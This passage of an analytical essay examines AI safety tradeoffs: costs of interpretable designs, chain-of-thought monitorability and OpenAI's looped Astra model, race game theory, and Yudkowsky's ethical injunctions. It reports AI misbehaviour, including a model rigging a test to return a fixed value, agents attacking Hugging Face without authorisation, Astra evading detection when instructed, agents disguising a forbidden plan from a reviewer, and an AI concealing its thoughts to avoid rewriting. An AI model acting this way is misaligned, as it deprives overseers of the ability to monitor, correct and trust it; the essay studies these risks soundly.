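Mack and colleagues call the extra computing time an "interpretability tax". Their larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters, needed 6.7 times as much training text as a dense model to reach the same level (20 billion tokens against 3 billion). It also took 1.22 times as long to process each token. Training therefore takes about eight times as much computing time, and the researchers put the likely range at 8 to 14 times. A smaller model, with about 200 million parameters, needed 9.4 times as much text, so the tax may shrink as models grow, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

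The finished models did as well on standard tests as the dense models they were matched with, and Mack and colleagues see no obvious ceiling on the design's abilities. But all of these models were weak. The larger one scored 38.5% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would give 25%. A ceiling might show up only in far more capable models.

This design gives up less capability, but the gain in analysability is also smaller. The lists cover only some of the network's parts, and leave out the attention mechanism that moves information between words. The researchers could change the model's answers by editing fewer features than in a dense network. But a language model's descriptions of these features were less accurate than its descriptions of features that standard tools had extracted from a dense network.

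### Reasoning in text or in internal vectors

The developers of leading models have adopted neither of these designs. They instead have partial access to a model's reasoning through its written chain of thought.

Suppose a developer asks a model to repair a program that is failing a test. The model writes that the test expects the number 12, so it could make the program return 12 every time. Someone reading this can stop the model before it makes that change. If the same reasoning happened entirely in the model's internal numbers, the first sign of trouble would be a program that passed its test but didn't work.

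A model can lose information when it has to put every intermediate result into words, because a token can carry much less than the model's internal state. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. An internal state might consist of 4,096 16-bit numbers, which hold 65,536 bits, or almost 4,000 times as much. A model can't use all of that capacity.

An ordinary transformer has to write down intermediate results and read them back if a calculation is long enough. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so the network can perform only a limited number of steps before it produces some text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites evidence that on sufficiently difficult tasks, written reasoning is a necessary part of the computation and therefore reveals it.

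A looped transformer avoids this limit by passing its internal state through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. In a *Fortune* article about OpenAI's Astra model, Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports that in some studies looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. If so, keeping all the reasoning in text takes two to ten times as much computing power. Kahn does not identify the studies or the size of the models, so these figures may not hold for the largest systems. Hidden reasoning is also commercially attractive because competitors can't copy it to train their own models.

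*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warned that developers could easily lose readable reasoning, and asked them to consider this when deciding how to build their models. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg, who had objected to Yudkowsky's plan 17 years earlier. Language models reason in readable text because of how current architectures work, not because anyone designed them to be readable, so a developer who adopts a more efficient architecture can give up readability without deciding to. The switch saves the developer money immediately, and the loss of readability may not matter until something goes wrong.

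### Astra

The warning soon applied to a real model. Kahn reports that OpenAI used looped layers in part of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Pachocki and his colleagues replied that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning readable. Several experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that even if OpenAI went no further, other companies might.

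The ability at stake, reading agents' reasoning, helped investigators after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation in July. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn it was one of the only ways they could piece together what had happened.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more detailed model card, which calls the decrease "substantial". According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over what it writes while reasoning and is less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The company says that preserving readable reasoning remains a core goal, but that it also needs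 other ways to check a model.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. A model's behaviour can improve while its reasoning becomes less readable, but a drop in flags is harder to interpret when the model has also become less likely to write down what it is doing. The improvement may well be real, because monitors can also see the model's actions.

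None of this shows how much a more readable design would have given up. Astra differs from Sol in many ways, and OpenAI's overview doesn't attribute the decline to the looped layers. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. If he is right, developers who reject looped layers will keep using the extra computation and may still lose some of the readability they wanted to preserve. To measure the tradeoff, someone would have to train two large models that differed only in the loops.

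### Designs that come with a proof

All the designs so far give people something to read, but in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a mathematical guarantee instead. In their approach, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is correct.

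Suppose an AI controls an insulin pump. The world model is a set of equations for how insulin, food and exercise affect blood sugar. The specification requires the patient's blood sugar to stay above a safe minimum. Before the pump delivers a dose, the verifier has to prove that the dose won't take the patient's blood sugar below that minimum.

The AI that proposes the doses could be an opaque network, because the pump delivers only doses that pass the check. Training costs would therefore not have to rise tenfold, let alone a hundredfold. But people would have to write the world model and the specification, the verifier would need time to find each proof, and the AI would have to forgo every good action that the verifier couldn't prove safe.

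Dalrymple and colleagues argue that such systems could plausibly remain competitive with AI that has no guarantees. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose AI of this kind, so there are no measurements to support or refute this claim.

The main objection is that nobody can prove the world model correct. Drinking alcohol can lower blood sugar for hours. If the equations omit this effect, the verifier may approve, with an error-free proof, a dose that harms a patient who has been drinking. Only observation can show whether a model fits the world, and observation, like any testing, may miss the case that matters.

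Engineers can tolerate this problem in pumps and pacemakers, which have a limited range of effects. They can also leave a margin for error, for example by requiring a dose to be safe under several different sets of equations. But an AI that negotiates contracts or designs its own successor would need a world model that covered people, companies and other AIs. That model would be so uncertain that a cautious margin for error might rule out almost everything useful the AI could do. The approach therefore looks practical for narrow tasks, but it could deprive a general intelligence of most of its capability.

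### Which costs lose a race?

A competitor can sometimes make up for an increase in computing by waiting for it to become affordable. If a design needs *k* times as much as its rival, and the amount a developer can afford grows by a factor of *g* each year, the delay is

ln *k* / ln *g* years.

The table applies this to the figures above, assuming that affordable computing power grows fourfold a year:

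| What the builders keep | Extra computing for equal performance | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in text, without loops | 2 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1.7 years |
| Short lists of active features | 8 to 14 times | 1.5 to 1.9 years |
| Very few connections | 100 to 1,000 times | 3.3 to 5.0 years |

These delays are rough estimates, because the ratios for the two analysable networks come from small models and may change at larger sizes. The delays would be longer if growth were slower.

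A project with a large enough budget can avoid the delay. If an analysable design costs ten times as much to build, a project with ten times its rivals' budget can finish at the same time as they do. Yudkowsky feared the opposite situation, in which the evolutionary projects had ten times the funding. A project can also get more programmer-hours by hiring more people, though they will not all work as efficiently as the first few.

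The computing power needed to run a system matters more for a seed AI than for most software, because a system that does research keeps using it long after the initial training run is over. If each of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's research platform had needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, the same hardware could have supported only 30 to 300. A careful project could match its rival's first version and still fall behind because its later versions arrived more slowly.

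Builders could limit the extra computing power needed by making only part of the system analysable. The part that evaluates successors is an obvious choice, because its mistakes carry over into every later version. If it uses 1% of the system's computing power and making it analysable increases that use tenfold, the total rises by only 9%. If its use increases a thousandfold, the total would be about 11 times as high. This approach requires separating the evaluator from the rest of the system, which nobody knows how to do in a language model. The evaluator would also have to be capable enough to detect a fault in a successor more intelligent than itself.

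Spending more or starting earlier can't overcome a limit on final ability. If an analysable design stops improving well below its rival's level, the rival will eventually overtake it, however long its lead. The trouble Gao and colleagues had with larger sparse networks might reflect such a limit, or only the methods they had. Mack and colleagues found no limit, but their models were too small to rule one out. Nobody has measured how much capability any analysable design gives up at the level of ability where a system could redesign itself.

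## When would a race make the less predictable design the better bet?

Under the race exception, a builder who prefers analysable designs may still accept an emergent one if a more dangerous rival would otherwise finish first. The emergent design is riskier than the analysable one, but it may be safer than what the rival would build. The builder therefore has to judge how dangerous the rival is and how much safety they would give up for the extra speed.

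### What Yudkowsky allowed in 2001

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky accepted that some risk was unavoidable and wanted builders to compare risks. He thought that people who find every threat to human survival equally unacceptable will choose badly. They may reject a plan that definitely carries a 20% risk in favor of one with an alleged 5% chance of no risk and a 95% chance of a 90% risk. The second plan's total risk is about 86% (0.95 × 0.9).

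He used a similar comparison to argue that an AI is safe enough to launch when waiting would add little safety compared with the risk that biological warfare, military nanotechnology or someone else's unfriendly AI would destroy humanity first. Suppose another year of work would raise an AI's chance of being safe from 88% to 90%, but the chance of such a catastrophe during that year is 10%. Waiting would lower the chance of a good outcome from 88% to 81%.

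Yudkowsky described blind evolution as a "last-ditch final stand" for a world where self-replicating machines were already consuming the Earth. Humanity would have almost no other chance of surviving, so even a small chance of getting a Friendly AI by luck would be an improvement. A team that merely fears its rival can't assume the odds are that bad, because the rival's AI might turn out to be safe.

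He also set lighter requirements for companies. A non-profit institute like his own should add safety features two or more steps before its AI needed them. A company that seriously expected to exceed human-level AI should stay one step ahead and concentrate on the 10% of the Friendliness content that provides 90% of the benefit. He recognised that company researchers might have less freedom in how they spent their time, and thought that no particular commercial system was likely to threaten humanity in 2001. But he still wanted companies to keep their designs analysable and give their systems explicit, unified goals, so that they could add more safety later.

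A company that followed these lighter rules might face a hard takeoff before it was ready. Yudkowsky's remedy was a controlled ascent, in which an AI that could begin a hard takeoff holds back while its programmers catch up on its safety. A simple version counts the AI's improvements to itself. If the AI normally makes 1,000 a day, it might stop improving itself once it has made 50,000 that the programmers have not approved. If the count still reached 51,000, the system would save its state and shut down.

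Yudkowsky wanted this delay to be short enough that a careless project would gain no significant advantage from it. A team with a six-month lead can wait three weeks and stay ahead, but a team with a three-week lead would lose its whole lead. The time needed to find a fault depends on the fault, not on how close the rival is. A close race therefore allows little checking, even if the AI needs a lot.

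### A rule for the exception

Assume that the first AI anyone finishes decides the outcome. Five probabilities are then enough to compare the two designs. Let *wA* and *wE* be a team's chances of finishing first with the analysable and the emergent design, *pA* and *pE* the chances that each design is safe, and *r* the chance that the rival's AI is safe.

If the team builds the analysable design, the outcome is safe if the team wins with a safe AI or the rival does. The total chance is

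*wA* × *pA* + (1 − *wA*) × *r* = *r* + *wA*(*pA* − *r*).

The right-hand side starts with the chance of safety if the rival always won. It then adds the improvement from sometimes replacing the rival's AI with a safer one. The same calculation for the emergent design gives *r* + *wE*(*pE* − *r*). So if *r* is below *pE*, the emergent design is the better bet only when

*wE*(*pE* − *r*) > *wA*(*pA* − *r*).

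If *r* is at least *pE*, switching can't help, because the team would be hurrying to replace the rival's AI with one that is no safer.

The figures below are invented for illustration. The rival's AI has a 0.3 chance of being safe:

| Design | Chance of finishing first | Chance that the design is safe | Total chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysable | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| Emergent, somewhat faster | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
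| Emergent, much faster | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Emergent, much faster but less safe than believed | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.405 |

The emergent design improves on the rival's AI by 0.3, half as much as the analysable design does. It is therefore the better bet only if it wins more than twice as often, which means *wE* must be above 0.6.

Even at 0.7, switching gains only three percentage points, and the gain disappears if *pE* is below about 0.56. If a team switches because it believes *pE* is 0.6 when it is really 0.45, the chance of a safe outcome falls from 0.48 to 0.405. Builders know an emergent design mainly from tests, so *pE* is hard to estimate, and a team that wants to win may overestimate it.

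The exception also weakens quickly if the rival is more careful than the team thinks. If *r* is 0.5, the analysable design gives 0.62 and the much faster emergent design gives 0.57. A team that already has a good chance of winning also has little reason to switch. With *r* at 0.3 and *wA* at 0.5, the analysable design gives 0.6, and the emergent design could match that only if it were certain to finish first. The race exception therefore applies to a team that expects to lose to a rival whose AI would probably be a disaster.

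### How mistaken distrust makes a race

Suppose two equally careful teams are each building an analysable design with a 0.9 chance of being safe, so the outcome has that chance whoever wins. But each team believes the other's AI has only a 0.3 chance of being safe. Each calculates from the rule that switching to an emergent design would raise the overall chance of a safe outcome from 0.48 to 0.51. Both teams switch, and the actual chance falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

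Both teams applied the rule correctly to a false estimate of *r*. If either had known the true figure was 0.9, it would have seen that no gain in speed could justify switching. Now each team can see that its rival is building something dangerous, which seems to confirm its false estimate.

A team that discovers its rival has switched has no reason to follow if it cares only about safety. The rival's design now has a 0.6 chance of being safe, the same as the team's own emergent design would have. Staying with the analysable design gives a 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69 chance of a safe outcome, whereas following gives 0.6. The rival's switch is therefore a poor argument for the exception, which requires the rival's design to be less likely to be safe than the team's own would be after switching.

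### Racing to the precipice

Teams with no mistaken beliefs can also race if each wants to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

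A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who succeeds if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

The model predicts that teams will settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choices. They might reach it gradually, as each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others' cuts.

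The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

1. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*.
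2. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting another team win, so it gains *εse*/*µ*.
3. It would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, so it loses *ε*/*n*.

At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or full safety if that is more than 1. More enmity or more teams therefore mean less safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

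| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities does harm. A team that learns it is weak will cut its precautions to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead of the second team chooses a safety level of 0.4, because if it took more care, the second team could gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking.

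These patterns have exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, the race is safer if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

For the choice of design, *µ* is the most important quantity in the model. A high *µ* means skill decides the race and skipping precautions gains little. When *µ* is close to 0, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. If an emergent design would save years and the leading teams are months apart, *µ* is low. Armstrong and colleagues thought the technology largely determines *µ*, but suggested directing research towards approaches that offer little reward for taking risks. Making analysable designs easier to build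 would reduce that reward.

The result about information covers only what teams know about each other's capability. The two careful teams in the earlier example would have avoided their race if they had known of each other's precautions. A team that wants to calm a race might therefore publish its safety work and say less about its progress. However, a rival may not believe safety claims it can't check against the system itself.

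### When a disaster costs more than losing

In the 2013 model, enmity stops at 1, so a rival's victory can be as bad as a disaster but no worse. At full enmity, a team has no reason to prefer its rival's safe AI to human extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction in a model of two states that can each race or pause. It lets the loss from an uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, exceed the value of a safe victory, which is set at 1. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none.

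In this model, a "pause" for safety slows a project without stopping it, so a state that pauses can still finish first if it is far enough ahead. Pausing is therefore close to choosing a slower, more careful design.

A simplified version with invented odds shows how the choice depends on *C*. Suppose two equally capable states each value the other's safe victory at 0. If only one of them races, it finishes first 80% of the time. Each state's average payoff is then:

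| Own choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.12*C* |
| Race | 0.68 − 0.12*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

Whatever its rival does, each state does better by racing if *C* is below 1.5 and by pausing if *C* is above 7.5. Between those values, each state does best by matching its rival. Both would prefer a joint pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. Roussel and colleagues call these three situations Preemption, Safe Harmony and Trust, respectively. They also describe a fourth, Subversion, in which a leading state is careful and a weaker one races to overtake it.

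The thresholds fall if losing is less terrible. They drop from 1.5 and 7.5 to 0.25 and 3.25 if each state values the other's safe victory at 0.5 instead of 0. Roussel and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model. They also find that uncertainty about whether anyone can build a superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, and that near-equal rivals are most tempted to race.

They concede that the conditions for a pause currently look limited, but argue that fear of losing control is growing, citing, among other evidence, a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Polls are weak evidence about what a government would do if it thought a rival was close to winning. The case for pausing also depends on the choice of 15% and 0%. Any real careful design would carry some risk, which would make pausing less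 attractive than it looks here.

### How much does finishing first matter?

The rule and the race models both give the winner a large influence over what happens next. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-developed the 2013 model, called the extreme form of this influence a decisive strategic advantage, defined as enough of a lead "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). Bostrom thought a fast takeoff would make such an advantage likely because the leading project could complete its takeoff before the next one had begun. During a slow takeoff, several projects could advance together.

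Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough to dominate rivals, even with very powerful AI. An AI at capability level 30 might dominate rivals still at level 15 but not those at level 29. A leader may also struggle to keep its lead, because rivals can steal its model or sabotage its data centres. AI companies are generally thought to reach only level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of computer security, where the top level would stop attacks by the best-resourced states.

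If they are right, a race is a weaker reason to make an exception. A careful team might still have time to influence the outcome after finishing second, and a hasty team might not be able to stop a reckless rival from finishing soon after it. A rival could also steal the hasty team's system and continue without whatever precautions that team had taken.

A hard takeoff would restore the advantage of finishing first, but it would also make an emergent design more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this argument about states in *The Manhattan Trap*. A system gives a state a decisive military advantage only if its abilities improve extremely fast, and methods of control are most likely to fail then. Losing control would also do the most harm if the system could overwhelm every army.

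The team should therefore estimate *pE* for the situation in which finishing first matters. Suppose an emergent design has a 0.75 chance of being safe in a slow takeoff and a 0.45 chance in a hard one. If the two are equally likely, the average is 0.6. But if finishing first is decisive only in a hard takeoff, the figure to use in the rule is 0.45, and switching lowers the chance of a safe outcome in the earlier example. (This assumes that a hard takeoff would do less damage to the other estimates. If *pA* and *r* fell in the same proportion as *pE*, the comparison between the designs would come out the same way as before.)

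### Is racing the only alternative to losing?

So far we have assumed that the rival's behaviour is fixed. Katzke and Futerman give an example of a state that accepts this assumption and decides to build a superintelligence. The United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling the system, so building it carries a 10% risk of disaster. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and the US considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control. Building looks better because 10% is less than 20%. But if an agreement reduced the chance of China building one to 5%, holding back would be the better choice.

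Advocates of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it can trust the other to do the same. They assign 10 points to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it should get 2 and the other 0. (These last two values are swapped in their table, which would make holding back the best choice even against a rival that races.) With these payoffs, holding back has the higher expected score if there is more than a one in nine chance that the rival will hold back too.

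That low threshold comes from the numbers they chose, which make racing alone far worse than mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead start from a prisoner's dilemma that gives 3 points each for mutual restraint, 2 each for a mutual race, 4 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

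The adjusted payoffs alone still don't favour restraint. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint both give 3. If the rival races, racing gives 1 and restraint gives 0. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race. The argument depends on the further claim that a state can make its rival less likely to race by showing restraint itself. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the rival would hold back if this state raced. Restraint then has the higher average payoff only if it would raise that chance above about 47%.

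There is limited evidence about how far one real government can influence another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to human-level AI was under way, citing relatively low government investment and the free movement of researchers between countries. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still judge that China does not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, while American politicians increasingly speak as if it were. If they are right, the US risks starting the race it fears, much as the two careful teams did.

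Critics reply that restraint is naive. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that the head of China's Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's announcement is limited evidence of a government's plans, but it shows that a state can't count on every foreign developer to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

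Another argument for speed is that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and can use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have each generation of systems for only half as long before a more capable one replaces it. Competition also encourages developers to assign people and AI to making systems more powerful. Researchers with very fast AI assistants might keep up with the doubled pace, but only if their employers let them use the assistants for safety research.

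Racing can also cause a disaster before anyone finishes. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the leader's data centres. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than missiles, so two states might each believe they would win a war. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligence. If he is right, states have less reason to attack a leader, but also less reason to fear losing the race.

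The risk of war matters to the rule because the gains from switching can be small. In the earlier example, the much faster emergent design raised the chance of a safe outcome from 0.48 to 0.51. If switching also added a 6% chance of a ruinous war, that would cancel the gain.

### Making the rival safer

A team that expects to lose may do more good by making its rival's AI safer than by hurrying its own. In the example, the team loses 70% of the time with its analysable design, so the outcome depends heavily on the rival's safety. If the team could raise *r* from 0.3 to 0.35, the total would rise from 0.48 to 0.515, slightly above the 0.51 from switching. Raising *r* to 0.4 would give 0.55. Helping the rival would also avoid the danger of provoking it.

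In 2001, Yudkowsky similarly hoped that his institute would employ a "Friendship Evangelist" to help other AI projects with their safety work. This person would know the institute's research but take no part in building its AI, so they could sign other projects' secrecy agreements. He also preferred informal pressure from knowledgeable people over regulation, because he expected lawmakers to require features that sounded absolute but would not work.

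Advice is useful only if the rival wants it. For a rival that would cut corners to win, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum propose agreements that penalise this. States could require safety tests, verify that others had done them and impose severe economic sanctions on those that had not. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Their expectation looks doubtful because the Claude models Anthropic sells to the public also do part of the company's AI research. Inspectors might still be able to monitor the largest data centres.

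States could also threaten to sabotage any project that went too far, as Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 under the name mutually assured AI malfunction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the proposal deserves study because it could buy time, but they see two weaknesses. If security improved enough to stop cyberattacks and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat. And as algorithms and chips improved, developers would eventually stop needing the large data centres that make good targets.

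### From rejecting a ban to demanding one

In 2001 Yudkowsky rejected relinquishment, the policy of preventing anyone from developing a technology. Its advocates wrote that "we" must give up dangerous technologies, but he thought humanity was too divided to act as a single "we". Even if most countries banned AI, growing computing power would let countries that ignored the ban build it, then smaller groups, and finally a lone programmer. He suggested that anyone who thought the world could give up computing progress should first get it to give up nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses.

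He expected, as Goertzel and Pitt later did, that a failed ban would give the lead to less careful groups. He thought it would also drive AI projects out of public view. In the rule's terms, a ban that only careful teams obey reduces their chance of finishing first to zero and leaves everyone with *r*.

He has since reversed his position. In a 2023 *Time* article, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He expected that if anyone built a superhuman AI under conditions like those at the time, everyone on Earth would most likely die.

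If he is right about this, applying the race exception would gain almost nothing. Suppose the analysable design has a 10% chance of being safe, the emergent design 5% and the rival's AI 2%. With the earlier chances of finishing first (0.3 and 0.7), either design gives about a 4% chance overall that the first AI is safe. Attempting a moratorium would be better than either if it had even a 10% chance of lasting until people could build a safe AI. Someone who thinks that present methods will probably produce a safe AI has much less reason to accept the drawbacks of a halt.

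The moratorium he now wants is worldwide and enforced, which addresses part of his own objection to a ban that only careful teams would obey. It doesn't address his point about computing power. If training a dangerous AI becomes cheaper every year, enforcement has to cover smaller and smaller projects, and if the halt eventually failed, more teams could be able to race than when it began. The halt's value would then depend on whether researchers had used the time to make a safe design faster to build.

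## Why might builders be poor judges of their own exception?

The race exception depends on a team's own estimates of how dangerous its rival is and how safe its emergent design would be, and the team may be hoping for particular answers. Yudkowsky thought people were so unreliable at this kind of judgement that in some matters they should adopt an ethical injunction, a rule with no exceptions. He thought they would break such a rule by mistake more often than correctly.

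### A sound principle that people misuse

Yudkowsky accepts that if actions are judged by their results, a good enough end can justify almost any means. He objects to acting on this principle because people who decide that the end justifies the means in a particular case are usually wrong. In 2001 he pointed to the many people in history who claimed that breaking their principles was justified by a benefit to everyone, which never appeared.

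He compared injunctions to ordinary habits. Leaving early for the airport wastes half an hour on most trips, but it prevents the occasional missed flight that would ruin a whole day. A traveller could recalculate the margin before every trip, but would be doing so while wanting five more minutes to read email. Choosing the margin once, when nothing is tempting, and sticking to it works better. Similarly, a cookie has only 50 calories, but a dieter who eats one "just once" will probably reason the same way on the next hundred occasions, which adds up to 5,000. A team that skips one safety analysis because a rival has announced a new model should likewise expect another announcement, and the same temptation, next month.

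Yudkowsky thought that people tend to use an exception when a principle is inconvenient, whether or not the exception applies. His 2008 post *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* traces this to evolution. People who openly want power for themselves meet resistance. According to the summary in Alignment Forum's *Ethical Injunction*, the cleanest way to avoid looking corrupt is to sincerely believe that power will not corrupt you. Humans may therefore have evolved to seek power with good intentions and then use it for themselves.

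He calls a brain with this bias "corrupted hardware". Its owner can't find the fault by thinking harder, because the same brain does the thinking. He therefore proposes the odd-sounding rule that nobody should cheat to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would help the tribe. He prefers this wording to "even when it seems to help" because people would reply that in their case it really would help.

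The evolutionary explanation is hard to test, and Yudkowsky did not measure how often people misjudge such cases. But even if it is wrong, the worry about builders remains, because staff at an AI company may have salaries, shares and reputations that depend on the company continuing to compete. That is reason enough to doubt their estimate of how dangerous a rival is.

The argument depends on the direction of the bias. Yudkowsky imagines creatures that exaggerate the harm they do to others. Without a rule telling them to benefit themselves anyway, they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. A very cautious team might overestimate the danger of an emergent design, and a strict rule would then make its mistake worse.

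### How much does feeling justified prove?

Yudkowsky describes his argument as Bayes' rule applied to a person's own thoughts. The builders' belief that an exception is warranted is a piece of evidence, like a positive result on a medical test, and its value depends on how often it turns up when it is false. If *W* means that the exception is warranted and *B* means that the builders believe it is, then

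P(*W* | *B*) = P(*B* | *W*)P(*W*) / [P(*B* | *W*)P(*W*) + P(*B* | not *W*)P(not *W*)].

In an invented example, 10 of every 1,000 teams that consider an exception (1%) have a case that warrants one. Builders recognise 90% of these cases, or 9 teams, but also believe an exception is warranted in 20% of the other 990, or 198 teams. Of the 207 teams that feel justified, 9 are right, or about 4%.

The belief is still evidence, since it raises the probability from 1% to 4%. Other figures would give very different results:

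| Exception is warranted | Builders believe it when it is | Builders believe it when it isn't | Chance that their belief is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 1% | 100% | 20% | 5% |
| 1% | 90% | 2% | 31% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.5% | 65% |
| 20% | 90% | 20% | 53% |

Getting better at recognising real emergencies hardly helps. Builders' belief that an exception is warranted becomes more likely to be right than wrong only if the false-alarm rate falls below about 0.9%, or if exceptions are warranted in more than about 18% of cases. Nobody knows the true figures, because no team has yet faced this choice with a fully self-improving AI. If several reckless projects were close to finishing, someone could reasonably assume that exceptions are warranted in 20% of cases instead of 1%, and the belief would then be more likely right than wrong.

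With 9 right beliefs to 198 wrong ones, acting on the belief makes sense only if a correct exception does more than 22 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm. In the earlier race example, switching to the much faster design raised the chance of a safe outcome by 3 percentage points if the team had judged the design's safety correctly, and lowered that chance by 7.5 points if the team had overestimated its safety. The team should then switch only if it is at least 71% sure of its judgement. If a correct switch would instead raise the chance by 48 points, because disaster was otherwise almost certain, the team would need to be only about 14% sure. With 9 right beliefs to 198 wrong ones, the probability of being right is about 4%, which is too low in both cases.

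*Ethical Injunctions*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, argues that even a team that understands this bias shouldn't try to correct for it by demanding stronger evidence and then trusting the result, partly because the bias can affect the correction too. In 2001 he had made a similar point about people who admit that this reasoning usually fails but think they are a special case. People who thought so in the past were often wrong. Some exceptions are warranted, but that doesn't help a team that can't tell whether its own is one of them.

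He also noticed that people who believe they have become wiser than their ethics always want looser rules. Learning more about a risk should sometimes lead to stricter rules. A team can check its own history for this pattern. If it has revised its safety rules several times and loosened them every time, convenience may have influenced the revisions.

### When the AI makes the exception

Yudkowsky applied the argument to young AIs as well as people. His example is again the injunction against hiding anything from the programmers. A young AI might predict that its programmers would panic and rewrite it if they found out what it was thinking, and conclude that it could do more good by keeping quiet. But the programmers know far more about Friendliness than a young AI does, so their panic would probably be justified.

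He expected people to make mistakes because of bias, but a young AI to make them because it was ignorant or unfinished. He thought the AI would be more likely to break this injunction when it shouldn't than when it should, and that a mistaken violation would do far more harm than a justified one would do good. Anyone who discovered a violation would also become extremely suspicious of the AI.

It is hard to say when the injunction should end. A mature AI might have a good reason to conceal something, but a young AI that decides it is mature enough is probably malfunctioning. Yudkowsky tentatively proposed letting the AI ignore the injunction once its intelligence was well above human level. He thought a Friendly AI would judge its own intelligence honestly because it would lack the human tendency to overrate oneself when an injunction gets in the way. In the 2008 post, he compared a Friendly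 AI being corrupted by power to its transistors starting to bleed.

This confidence suits an AI whose designers have specified its motives, but it suits a trained language model much less well. Such a model learns from human writing, which is full of self-justification, and training then rewards it for succeeding. In the tests of automated alignment research, a few of the agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past a reviewer. This shows that an AI may hide things from its overseers without any evolved desire for power, though it doesn't show that the agents considered themselves justified.

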